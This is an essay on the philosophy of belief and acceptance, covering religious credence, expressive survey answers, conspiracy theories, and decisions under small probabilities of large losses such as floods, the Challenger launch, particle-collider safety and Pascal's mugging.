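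People also make statements to persuade. A dealer says that a used car is reliable because he wants to sell it, and critics accuse AI companies of talking up the danger of their products as a kind of advertising. An obvious motive makes a statement weaker evidence of what the speaker believes, but it doesn't show that he disbelieves it. The dealer may think the car is excellent. Suppose a buyer thinks it equally likely that the dealer does or doesn't believe the car is reliable. If the dealer would praise it 90 per cent of the time when he believed this and 60 per cent of the time when he didn't, hearing the praise should raise the buyer's credence that he believes it from 0.5 to only 0.6.

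### Two attitudes or one

In *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen (2014) argues that professing a religious doctrine often involves a different attitude from believing that the shop is open. He calls the first attitude religious credence and the second factual belief. He uses "religious credence" to mean a way of treating an idea, rather than a degree of confidence in it. This attitude is closer to imagining than to ordinary belief, and it forms part of who a person is.

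He gives three marks of factual belief:

- People use it in every setting. Someone who believes that a chair is broken avoids sitting on it at home, at work and at a wedding.
- People draw inferences from it even while they are imagining something else. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone still believes that it is a banana, and isn't surprised when nobody answers.
- Contrary evidence tends to destroy it. Someone who thinks the water cooler is full stops thinking so when she sees that it is empty.

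Religious credences generally lack these marks and have three of their own. People treat them as bearing on how they ought to live. People also elaborate on them freely. Religious specialists among the Kwaio make up new details about their ancestors, whereas Van Leeuwen, who believes that he has almonds in his cupboard, does not invent the further belief that they are roasted. And people give up religious credences when they lose faith in a special authority. In a study of people who left cults, a conflict of values, such as discovering that the guru had behaved immorally, set off the final stage of doubt in 71% of cases.

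His main evidence that setting matters comes from the Vezo of Madagascar. Rita Astuti and Paul Harris found that the Vezo speak of dead ancestors as present and powerful when they have a tomb to build or an illness to explain, but in other contexts treat death as the end of a person.

In *The Trinity and the Light Switch*, Van Leeuwen argues that people have two attitudes because they use beliefs both to act effectively and to belong to a group, and only the first use requires truth. If he is wrong about which switch controls the light, he turns on the waste disposal unit. But he grew up in a strict Calvinist church, and professing the Trinity made him a member whether or not God is three persons. An attitude that guides action therefore has to follow the evidence closely, while one that marks membership doesn't have to and may even work better if it doesn't.

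He explains that last point with a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only leave. Van Leeuwen, in *Group identity and the willful subversion of rationality*, thinks religious believers make a similar move. If someone belongs to a group only while the evidence favours its doctrines, other members may fear that he will leave when the evidence changes. A member who professes something that no evidence could support shows that he will stay, and makes himself less welcome in other groups.

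*In the Mind or in the World*, by the psychologist Joseph Sommer (2026), argues that one kind of belief is enough to explain why religious and political beliefs are so stubborn. Sommer thinks beliefs differ because the evidence for them is in different places, and he calls evidence "local" when the believer has it to hand. People who disagree about whether it is raining can look out of the window, but two people who disagree about a tax policy each have only a small part of the evidence, and they have taken most of their conclusions from experts without the reasoning behind them. They can go on disagreeing even after hearing a good objection, because neither knows exactly what the objection would have to refute.

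Neil Levy, a philosopher at Macquarie University and Oxford, agrees with Sommer that there is only one kind of belief, but thinks Sommer has picked the wrong cause. In *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, Levy points out that people can have all the evidence and still need to defer to someone else. A mathematical proof is entirely on the page, but most readers have to take a mathematician's word that it works. His other example is the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the contestant may then switch. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant wrote that switching wins two times in three, more than 10,000 people, some with doctorates in mathematics, sent letters deriding her. They had every fact they needed but should still have deferred to her.

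Levy argues that people ignore evidence against such beliefs because they trust the source more than the evidence. He thinks they fail to act on the beliefs because they have often learned very little detail from the source. Someone may believe that all life has a common ancestor but know almost nothing else about evolution. She may then reason about viruses in a way that contradicts the theory because she doesn't see what it implies. Levy similarly finds it hard to act on his own belief that all people are equal, because it is hard to know what the belief requires. This kind of ignorance could explain only a little of why Daniel, the student who says cleaners deserve equal respect, talks over them, since he knows how to be polite and is polite to professors.

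Van Leeuwen replies that Levy has missed what makes religion distinctive. In the Gospel of John, Jesus blesses those who have believed without seeing. Levy would have to read this as advice to trust reliable witnesses, but Van Leeuwen thinks Jesus was asking Thomas to believe in another way altogether. The verse shows that some religious people value belief without evidence, but not whether they achieve it or whether what they achieve is a separate attitude.

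### What would decide between them

Both sides can explain most of the existing evidence. In one study, Christians bid more in a charity auction on Sundays than on other days. In other studies, Hindus played economic games more generously near a temple, and Muslims gave more to charity just after the call to prayer. Van Leeuwen treats such results as signs that religious credence guides people mainly in religious settings. Levy (2024) replies in *Believing in Shmeliefs* that people act on complicated beliefs when something reminds them to. He adds that even scientists fall back on unscientific intuitions under mental strain, and that nobody concludes from this that they don't believe the science.

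A better experiment would separate the reminder from the setting. Researchers could remind churchgoers of a doctrine at work on a Tuesday and spell out what it implies for a decision they are about to make. If they acted on it as readily as they do on Sundays, Levy's explanation would be enough. If they agreed that the doctrine was true and relevant but still did not act on it, Van Leeuwen's would look more plausible. Akrasia could produce the same result, so the experimenters would need a decision in which following the doctrine required little sacrifice.

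Researchers could also compare people who believe the same thing for different reasons. *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind* (Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, 2025) came close to this in three studies with 1,843 American adults. In one example, Jane thinks a Republican will win the next election because she has studied American politics, while Jack thinks so because it suits his political identity and shows his friends where he stands. Participants judged believers like these differently, even when the claim and the level of certainty were the same. Vesga and colleagues had predicted, for instance, that people would more naturally describe Jane as thinking something with a certain probability, and Jack as simply believing it. Participants also made different predictions about what the two kinds of believer would do.

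These studies are about how people think about other people's minds. The researchers argue that people would be unlikely to draw the distinction so consistently if it didn't reflect a real difference, and they call this indirect support for two kinds of belief. The support is weak, because people can agree on a mistaken picture of the mind. A direct test would recruit real people like Jane and Jack who were equally confident, show them the same bad poll and see who changed their mind. They would also have to trust pollsters equally, because otherwise Levy could explain any difference by deference.

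In the abstract of *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* (2024), Levy says that a belief's content explains the odd behaviour in many cases but far from all. His simpler explanation for much of the rest is that people don't mean what they say.

### Paying people to be accurate

Expressive responding means answering a question to show loyalty or feeling instead of saying what one thinks is true. Surveys in the United States regularly find that Democrats and Republicans give different answers to factual questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. The gap may reflect both different beliefs and respondents showing support for their party.

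Researchers can test whether people believe their survey answers by paying them for correct ones. In experiments published in 2015 by John Bullock and colleagues, and separately by Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna, the gap between the parties was considerably smaller among respondents who could earn money for correct answers than among those who could not. Later research gave less support to the idea that most of this disagreement is expressive, meaning that people answer to support their party rather than to state what they believe. Adam Berinsky (2018) found little expressive responding in surveys about political rumours, including the rumour that Barack Obama is a Muslim, and Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) found that large gaps between the parties remained when they paid for accuracy.

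To see what these results can show, imagine a respondent choosing between two answers, one that flatters his party and one that does not. Giving the flattering answer is worth *b* to him. The experimenter pays *m* for a correct answer, and he thinks there is a probability *q* that the unflattering answer will earn the money. He can expect *b* + (1 − *q*)*m* from the flattering answer and *qm* from the other, so he switches when

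*m*(2*q* − 1) > *b*

Suppose cheering is worth 50 cents to the respondent. If he is 90% sure that the unflattering answer will earn the money, he will give it for any payment above about 63 cents. If he is only 60% sure, it takes more than $2.50. An experimenter who offered him a dollar would then see him stick to the flattering answer and might conclude that he believed it, although he thinks it is probably wrong. If payment changes his answer, he was probably cheering before, but a gap that remains under payment doesn't prove that people are sincere.

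A gap can also remain because people are guessing. Levy gives the example of a survey respondent who has never before heard the suggestion that Hillary Clinton gave uranium to Russia. He has no opinion about it, so he asks himself whether it is the kind of thing she would do. If his answer is his best guess, paying him won't change it. He isn't lying, but he had no such belief before the survey, and he may never think about it again.

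If payment closes the gap, that does not prove that people were insincere either. In the formula, *q* is the respondent's probability that the experimenter will pay for an answer, which may differ from his probability that the answer is true. Levy objects to the whole method on these grounds. A man who is certain that the government falsifies its unemployment figures will also expect a university researcher to use them. He can give the official figure for the dollar and still believe the figure is false. Payment may also make people think harder, in which case their first answers were careless rather than insincere.

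Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks avoided most of these problems by asking a question that people could answer by looking. Soon after Donald Trump's first inauguration in 2017, when his supporters and opponents were arguing about the size of the crowd, they showed people unlabelled photographs of that inauguration and Obama's first, and asked which showed more people. The Obama crowd was plainly larger, but 15% of those who said they had voted for Trump chose the Trump photograph. Clinton voters and independents showed no such tendency, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Levy, who later replicated the study with a colleague, considers it about the best evidence there is for expressive responding.

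The share of Trump voters who answer surveys insincerely could be higher or lower than 15%. Respondents had to recognise the photographs to know which answer favoured Trump, and some loyal supporters may have been unwilling to say something so obviously false. They might have been more willing to give a partisan answer about the deficit, where nobody could see that they were wrong. On the other hand, the dispute about the crowd was recent and probably tempted more people to take sides than a question about the deficit would.

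Some respondents give false answers for fun. In a survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 4% of American respondents said they had swallowed bleach to prevent or treat Covid-19. Litman and colleagues (2023) repeated the survey and added questions to catch people who were not answering seriously, such as whether they had ever died of a heart attack. After they removed people who said yes to such questions, and those who had swallowed a cleaning product accidentally or ticked the box by mistake, no reports of swallowing bleach to prevent or treat Covid-19 remained.

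To run a similar check on conspiracy theories, Ross, Levy and colleagues invented one in which the Canadian army is breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. Of 1,044 participants, 104 endorsed it. Of those 104, 68% also said that global warming is a hoax, compared with 14% of the other 940. Leaving out those 104 therefore lowers the share who called global warming a hoax from about 19% to 14%. For stranger theories, such as the claim that 5G phone masts spread the coronavirus, almost no sincere believers remained. But a few of the 104 may have sincerely believed in the raccoons, or agreed with any statement they were shown, so the check may also have removed some sincere believers in the other theories.

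### Conspiracy theories and the people who act on them

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier observes that most people who profess a conspiracy theory don't act as if it were true. His best-known example is Pizzagate, the theory that senior Democrats were abusing children at a pizzeria in Washington, DC. Polls suggested that millions of Americans believed it. If they were right, children were in danger at a known address and the authorities were doing nothing, yet hardly anyone went to help.

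Sommer says in their defence that most lived far from Washington and that confronting a gang of powerful criminals would have been dangerous. Levy answers that, if the polls were accurate, several hundred thousand believers lived within easy driving distance. Thousands of those would have owned guns and quite a few would have been police officers, so some would surely have organised a rescue.

Jesse Lopez and Sunshine Hillygus classed 55% of the people who reported believing the theory as likely to be insincere. But if 300,000 professed believers lived near Washington, removing 55% of them would still leave 135,000, far more than enough to surround a restaurant.

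Levy thinks many of the others had mistaken something they imagined for a belief, a state he calls a shmelief. Conspiracy theories are entertaining, and they let people play the hero. Someone starts by playing along, spends months among others doing the same, and gradually forgets that it is a game. Levy's evidence includes the clues these people collect. Some pointed out that "delta omicron", the names of two coronavirus variants, is an anagram of "media control", which seems unlikely to help anyone trying to find out where a virus came from. If Levy is right, someone could pass every test of sincerity, because he thinks he believes the theory, and still do nothing about it.

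A few people did act. In December 2016 a man from North Carolina drove to the pizzeria with a rifle, fired it inside, and gave himself up when he found no captive children. He treated the theory as a factual claim about a real building, and he accepted the evidence against it. Some flat-Earth believers have also tried to test their claim, and Levy accepts that people like this are sincere.

The crowd that invaded the US Capitol in January 2021 is harder for Levy to explain. Many of its members said that Joe Biden had stolen the election, and they risked prison and injury. Levy still counts some of them as having shmeliefs, and argues that they would hardly have done so much if they had remembered they were only imagining. But inaction was one of his main reasons for thinking that people with shmeliefs don't really believe what they say. If people can storm the Capitol because of a shmelief,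 an observer can no longer use action to tell it from a belief. Levy would then have to rely on how people handle evidence, which many real believers also do badly.

His own account of deference suggests another explanation for the difference between the Capitol and the pizzeria. He says that people who take a theory from someone they trust may also let that person decide what to do about it. Leaders gave the people who went to the Capitol a place and a date, and thousands of others went with them. Nobody of comparable standing had told the Pizzagate believers to go to the restaurant. Some who stayed home may have been cheering or playing, but others may have believed the theory and been waiting for instructions.

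## Relying on a claim without believing it

Nearly everyone who professed the Pizzagate theory stayed at home, so they asserted a claim without acting on it. People also act on claims they would not assert. A defence lawyer who privately thinks her client is guilty builds her whole case on his innocence. A builder who expects a job to take three weeks plans for five. They rely on the claim because it is a useful premise for the task, whether or not they believe it, and not out of self-deception or loyalty to a group.

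Relying on a claim without believing it, which philosophers call acceptance, explains some of the gap between what people believe and what they act on. Much of the rest arises more simply, because a small chance of a large loss can justify a precaution against something a person thinks will not happen.

### A policy instead of a feeling

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief, a passive feeling, from acceptance, an active policy. Someone who believes that it is raining feels that this is so and can't stop feeling it by an effort of will, while someone who accepts that it is raining has a policy of using the claim as a premise. Laura Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* quotes an earlier definition of Cohen's, in which accepting a claim means adopting "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it.

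Cohen's example is a defence lawyer who could not make herself believe that her client is innocent, whatever the fee, but who can decide to call witnesses and question the police as if he were. For Cohen, belief also comes in degrees, while acceptance is all or nothing. People who accept a claim are committed to whatever they can see follows from it, though they are often less consistent in what they believe. If the lawyer accepts that her client did not take the money, and that only he or the bookkeeper could have taken it, she has to accept that the bookkeeper took it.

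Cohen asked whether a jury's verdict should report what the jurors believe or what they accept. A juror who has read about the defendant's earlier convictions in a newspaper might not be able to help believing that he is guilty. She would have to vote to convict if the verdict reported her belief, but if it reported what she accepts, she could leave what she read out of her premises and acquit him.

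Michael Bratman was more interested in how acceptance changes with the task. In the main example of *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992), he has to decide whether to carry out a construction project all at once or in two stages. Each sub-contractor can give him only a range of likely costs. He takes for granted that every bill will come in at the top of its range, and checks whether he could pay. He would not make that assumption if someone offered him a bet on the total.

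Suppose six sub-contractors each quote between £8,000 and £12,000. The owner budgets £72,000 but bets that the total will be near £60,000. If both figures were beliefs about the total, he would be contradicting himself. On Bratman's view, he believes the lower figure and accepts the higher one for budgeting. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz 2022) quotes the four features Bratman uses to distinguish belief from acceptance, and the table applies them to the building project.

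| | Belief | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice** | The owner can't normally make himself believe a figure by deciding to. | He can decide to budget for the top price. |
| **Context** | He has the same opinion of the likely bill wherever he is. | He uses the top price for the budget and drops it for the bet. |
| **Reasons** | Only evidence about the bill should affect what he believes. | The harm of running out of money is also a reason. |
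| **Consistency** | His beliefs ought to fit together. | What he accepts for one purpose need not fit with what he accepts for another. |

People can't accept just anything. Lennertz points out that nobody can plan as if gravity did not apply to them, although anyone can imagine that it doesn't. Bratman also distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition and pretence. The owner's budget illustrates the difference, because he will sign contracts based on it. Similarly, an Afghan who distrusted Britain could have accepted a BBC report of a ceasefire in deciding to cross the street.

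The philosopher Bas van Fraassen uses "acceptance" for something closer to belief. Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, quotes his account from *The Scientific Image* (1980). On this account, someone who accepts a scientific theory believes that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true, including things nobody has observed yet. A physicist who accepts a theory of quarks believes that it correctly predicts every detector reading, but she need not believe that quarks exist. She also commits herself to using the theory's concepts in her research to deal with new results. That commitment isn't true or false, though she can hope that later work will vindicate it.

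Unlike the lawyer, who relies on a claim she thinks is false, the physicist believes every prediction she relies on. Van Fraassen's account therefore can't explain why someone would act on a forecast they think is wrong, because a forecast of a flood or a war is a claim about something observable. The account does fit an engineer who uses a computer model that represents a river as a row of identical boxes. She doesn't think rivers are like that, but she expects the model to predict water levels correctly. If she uses it to forecast a flood larger than any on record, her only evidence that it will be right is its success with smaller floods.

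### Whether acceptance is only credence plus stakes

Paglieri argues that most of Bratman's cases can be explained without acceptance. The owner of the building project thinks it unlikely that every bill will be at the top of its range, but he knows it is possible and badly wants to avoid running out of money. These beliefs and wishes are enough to explain his caution. A woman who grips her bag in a rough part of town likewise need not accept that each passer-by is a thief. She thinks that one of them might be, and gripping her bag takes little effort.

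He treats two of Bratman's other cases in the same way. In one, a man still invites a close friend to dinner after the friend is accused of a serious crime, but as a juror he would not assume that the friend was innocent. Paglieri says the man can have the same opinion of his friend's guilt on both occasions, but that he wants to be loyal as a host and right as a juror. In the other case, a soldier writes home in the morning that he may not live through the day, then plans his patrol as if he will. Paglieri thinks the soldier is determined not to let despair keep him from his duty. An even simpler explanation is that the plan will matter only if he survives to carry it out, so his chance of dying makes little difference to which plan is best.

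Putting figures on the building project tests the objection. Suppose the owner has £70,000, running out of money halfway would cost him £40,000, and splitting the project would add £3,000 to the bill. If there is a 10% chance that the total will exceed £70,000, doing everything at once carries an expected loss of £4,000, so he should split the project. If the chance is only 2%, the expected loss is £800 and he should do everything at once. But an owner who budgets for £72,000 will split the project in both cases, because £72,000 is more than he has. Accepting the top price therefore differs from weighing the probabilities, even though the two methods often lead to the same decision.

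Paglieri could answer that an owner who splits the project at 2% must have some further aim, such as sleeping well or avoiding the arithmetic. He may be right, but adding aims afterwards can explain any choice. A more informative explanation is that the owner never estimated the chance of overspending and instead used a rule that needs only six top prices and usually errs on the safe side.

Soter gives a different reason for keeping the concept of acceptance, which is that accepting a claim takes mental effort. Suppose you believe a friend will be late for lunch, as she usually is, but you decide to accept her promise to be on time. You arrive early, make no other plans and stop yourself from going over all the times she kept you waiting. Someone who believed the promise might behave the same way without trying. Soter thinks that people who accept a claim against their belief have to notice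 whenever the belief would guide them, block its influence and redirect their thinking. They are likely to slip back into relying on the belief when distracted.

If caution depended only on credence and stakes, people would have no effects of belief to block and no special reason to slip. So Soter's account makes a prediction that could count against Paglieri's. But her evidence is indirect. She relies on studies of how people control the effects of their emotions, and argues that they can control the effects of their beliefs by the same means. Those studies make it plausible that people can do this, but don't show that lawyers in court or owners with budgets are doing it.

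Paglieri keeps a place for acceptance, which he defines as a readiness to act on a claim when certain conditions hold. He defines belief as a readiness to act on the claim no matter what, which makes belief too rare. A man who believes that his ladder is sound may climb it himself but not let his daughter climb it. On Paglieri's definition, he doesn't believe that it is sound. It seems better to say that he does believe it, with a credence a little below 1, and that he is less willing to take the remaining risk with his daughter.

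The objection works well for most precautions, including the woman's grip on her bag, but less well for the defence lawyer. She has ordinary aims, such as doing her job properly and getting paid. However, her job is to argue from the premise that her client is innocent, whether she puts the chance of his guilt at 20% or 95%. A full description of what she is trying to do has to mention that she has agreed to use this premise.

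Distinguishing the two attitudes also helps explain how stakes affect people's standards of evidence. On one theory of self-deception, people demand more evidence before believing something when being wrong would be worse, and less when it would matter less. Lynch (2022), in *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction*, argues that this theory probably describes acceptance rather than belief. The building project supports his argument. When running out of money would be worse, the owner has more reason to budget for a high bill but no more reason to expect one.

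### The action threshold

Suppose that a house has a probability *p* of flooding and that a flood would cost its owner *L*. She can pay *C* for a barrier that removes a share *r* of the risk, which brings the probability down to *p*(1 − *r*). Without the barrier, her expected loss is *pL*. With it, she loses *C* for certain and expects to lose a further *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Subtracting one total from the other shows that the barrier is worth buying when

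*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *rL* gives her action threshold, which is the lowest probability at which the precaution is worth its cost:

*p* = *C*/(*rL*)

If the barrier costs £500, a flood would do £100,000 of damage, and the barrier would prevent nine floods in ten, the threshold is 500/(0.9 × 100,000), or about 0.56% (one chance in 180).

An owner who puts the chance of a flood at 1% is almost certain that her house will stay dry, and she will say so if asked. She should still buy the barrier, because it costs £500 and saves her £900 on average. In this sense, people are often right to act on a claim they think is false. But she does not treat the flood as a fact, whereas the lawyer does treat her client's innocence as one. An owner who treated the flood as a fact would also carry her furniture upstairs.

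Suppose a man lives directly below a cracked dam and is 90% sure that it will burst. The same barrier would do little against that much water, removing only one-thousandth of his risk. It would save him £90 on average, so it is not worth £500. His threshold is 500/(0.001 × 100,000), or 5. Since no probability can exceed 1, the barrier would not be worth buying even if he were certain the dam would burst. He may have a better option, such as moving house, but if he has none, he can be right to do nothing about a disaster he expects. A passer-by who judged how worried the two were by whether they had bought a barrier would conclude that the woman was more worried.

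The formula treats a loss of £100,000 as exactly 200 times as bad as a loss of £500. Someone who would go bankrupt after a flood may reasonably pay more than the formula allows, which lowers their threshold. The formula also compares the barrier only with doing nothing, although a cheaper precaution might work just as well.

Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends the part of this reasoning that concerns *L*. (He is a Cambridge philosopher, not the H. H. Price who wrote about the man in the cellar.) His rule is that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He takes an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency departments treat many people for heart attacks they turn out not to have, because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite error and let some guilty people go, because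 they especially want to avoid convicting the innocent.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, had warned six months earlier that the seals might fail. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, one saying he was "appalled", and the managers then overruled their engineers.

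Price also cites two estimates of how often a shuttle would be lost. NASA's managers said they aimed for one flight in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the figure at about one in 100. Suppose, for illustration, that these estimates applied to that morning's launch, that losing the shuttle was 10,000 times as bad as a delay, and that warmer weather would have removed nine-tenths of the risk. Waiting would then have been the better choice if the risk of losing the shuttle was above one in 9,000. The engineers' estimate is well above that threshold and the managers' is well below it, so people who agreed entirely about the value of the crew's lives could have disagreed about the launch.

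Price applies his rule to the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity, and criticises an editorial in *Nature* for dismissing it. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he puts at about one in ten million flights. But his rule leaves out *C* and *r*, and a threshold depends on them as much as on *L*. A study of a possible danger is cheap, so even a slight chance of catastrophe can justify one. Abandoning a technology is expensive, and a precaution that other people can easily get round removes little of the risk. Someone can therefore think that a danger deserves serious study and oppose a costly ban, without changing their estimate of how likely the danger is.

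### Using a number one only half trusts

The formula needs a value for *p*, and people often have to take one from a model they don't fully trust. Suppose that a new flood model gives the house a 30% chance of flooding. The owner thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is sound. If it isn't, she would put the risk at 2%. Her overall probability should be

0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.16

She should use 16%, even though she would not endorse the model's 30% and may never have thought of 16% until she did the sum. Suppose she could raise the floors of the house for £9,000, and this too would prevent nine-tenths of the damage. The threshold is 10%, so she should pay. If she dismissed the model because she had not made up her mind about it, she would be left with 2% and would wrongly do nothing. If she accepted the model, in Cohen's all-or-nothing sense, she would use 30% and would also pay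 £18,000 for the same work, although the threshold at that price is 20%, which is above 16%.

She can sincerely tell her neighbours that the model is probably wrong and still have good reason to go ahead with the work. If she gives the model a one-in-three chance of being sound, her probability of a flood is about 11%, which is still above the threshold for the £9,000 job. She should leave the floors alone only if she puts the model's chance of being sound below about 29%.

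Half-trusting a model also makes it worth checking, for the same reason that Ramsey's traveller crosses a field to ask the way. If the owner raises the floors now, she comes out £5,400 ahead on average. If a surveyor could first tell her for certain whether the model was sound, she would pay for the work only if it was. She would then be £18,000 ahead half the time and no worse off the other half, an average of £9,000. So she should be willing to pay the surveyor up to the difference, £3,600.

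These sums are accurate only if the figures for trust and for the fallback are. The 2% has to be the probability she would give if she learned that the model was worthless, and people may find that hard to judge once they have heard the figure of 30%. She may also be unable to say whether she trusts the model 20% or 80%, in which case her probability of a flood could be anything from 7.6% to 24.4%. That uncertainty doesn't affect the decision about the £500 barrier, since the whole range is far above 0.56%, but it does affect the decision about the floors, because the threshold of 10% lies inside the range.

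Lennertz proposes that people with a vague credence should accept a precise probability and act on that. Accepting 15%, for example, means using that number for the decision at hand without necessarily having a credence of 15%. He thinks the number should usually come from within the range of the person's credence. As an exception, someone who thinks there is at most a 5% chance that her keys are in her office may accept 25% if her partner would not otherwise help her look.

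Changing the accepted number too freely can lead a person to turn down a certain gain, as two bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga show. A person will be offered one bet immediately after the other. Bet A pays $15 if tomorrow is dry and loses $10 if it rains. Bet B pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it is dry. Anyone who takes both is certain to win $5. But suppose his credence in rain is vague, somewhere from 10% to 80%. If he uses 80% for Bet A, he expects to lose $5 on it and refuses. If he then uses 10% for Bet B, he expects to lose $7.50 and refuses that too. Both numbers are within his range, but by switching between them he has missed the certain $5. Lennertz thinks it can be rational to change the accepted number from one situation to another, but irrational to switch like this.

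### When the calculation itself may be wrong

The owner's doubts lowered the model's estimate from 30% to 16%. When a calculated risk is extremely small, doubt usually raises it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that an expert who calculates the chance of a catastrophe has really calculated its chance if the argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then

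P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The vertical bar means "given that". This is the same sum the owner did for her house, with "the model is sound" in place of *A*.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe will happen if the report is flawed. The possibility of a flaw alone contributes one in a million, so the reader should put the total at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

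One chance in a thousand is not a harsh judgement. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis estimating that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if they all examined papers as closely as the top journals do. Papers can also have serious flaws without being retracted. Physicists make mistakes too, even when they know lives are at stake. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got fifteen, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

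The same correction hardly affects moderate risks. An extra one in 100,000 turns a 10% risk into 10.001% but doubles a risk of 0.001%. The correction lowers very high estimates, because almost any fallback is lower than a calculated probability of 99.9999%.

Ord and colleagues apply the argument to particle accelerators, which some people feared might produce black holes or "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. One safety study put the risk from strange matter at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York below two in a billion per year. It reached this bound in about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the bound itself.

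The safety case turned out to have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth and Moon having survived billions of years of natural particle collisions. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had not survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it looks. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

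*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. If there were a one in 10,000 chance that the argument behind that number was flawed, and in that case a one in a million chance that the collider would destroy the Earth, the probability of disaster would be about 10⁻¹⁰. That is still tiny, but it is 10³⁰ times larger than Mangano's limit.

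Ord and colleagues also ask how small these numbers would have to be for the collider to be acceptable. The world then had 6.5 billion people. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They say it would be overly bold to assume this without an argument.

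The weakest step in Ord and colleagues' case is their estimate of the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Even if a proof that the collider is safe contains a mistake, the collider is dangerous only if several unlikely things are also true of black holes or strange matter. In their example of the one-in-a-billion report, they put the chance of disaster given a flaw at 0.1%, which would have satisfied the limit. They stress that their figures are only illustrations, and they are surely right that nobody had a good estimate of this probability. But the result depends on it, so a reader can get almost any answer by choosing a different value.

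They recommend reducing the chance of a flaw by finding independent arguments for the same conclusion. A 2008 study of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would quickly decay, that stable ones would probably keep the electric charge a dangerous one would need to lose, and that if dangerous ones could exist, cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The black holes could be dangerous only if all three arguments failed.

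Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be mistaken too. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that it is, and that she should take safety reports at face value. If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, she should still give 10% weight to the one in a million that their argument implies. Her estimate is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is a hundred times higher than the report's even though she thinks their argument is probably wrong.

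### Pascal's mugging

If tiny probabilities of huge losses can justify action, a person can demand almost anything by describing a large enough loss. Suppose an unarmed stranger stops a man in the street, asks for £100, and threatens to use magic to kill a trillion people in another universe if the man refuses. The man thinks this is absurd, but he can't give it a probability of exactly zero. Even if he values each life at only £1, his action threshold is 100/10¹², or one in ten billion. If his credence is lower than that, the stranger can lower the threshold by threatening more people.

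Price raises the objection that his own rule might prohibit almost everything if a big enough disaster makes any probability worth worrying about. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite reward makes it sensible to live as a believer.

One reply is that the man's credence should fall as the threat grows. The stranger can say "a quadrillion" as easily as "a trillion", so the larger number is no better supported, and the power to kill that many people would be even more extraordinary. If the man divides his credence by ten whenever the stranger multiplies the victims by ten, the expected loss stays the same and the stranger gains nothing by exaggerating. But this works only if his credence keeps falling at least this fast, however large the number gets. Evidence about strangers and magic does not obviously require that, and he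 may only be choosing the credences that let him keep his money.

Ord and colleagues answer a similar complaint, that their argument would forbid dropping a pencil because nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do this, and that the world seems just as likely to end because someone did not drop one, so the two expected losses cancel out. The man in the street can give much the same reply, since paying a person who claims to have murderous powers might encourage him to use them. The reply is less useful for the colliders, because physicists had described how strange matter might consume the Earth, but nobody had described how leaving the machine off would destroy it.

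A simpler policy is to ignore every probability below some limit, such as one in a million. Under this policy, an activity with a one in two million chance of killing everyone would count as safe each time, even though doing it a million times would carry about a 39% chance of disaster. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the whole series of actions, and people would have to agree on which actions belonged to it.

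Price says that any practical response has to depend on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. He adds that the objection does not affect the debate about AI, where the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". This is a good answer to anyone who compares an expert's 10% to a mugger's threat. It doesn't establish that the experts are right, but even someone who only half trusts a 30% estimate, like the owner of the house, is left with a probability far higher than the tiny ones a mugger relies on.

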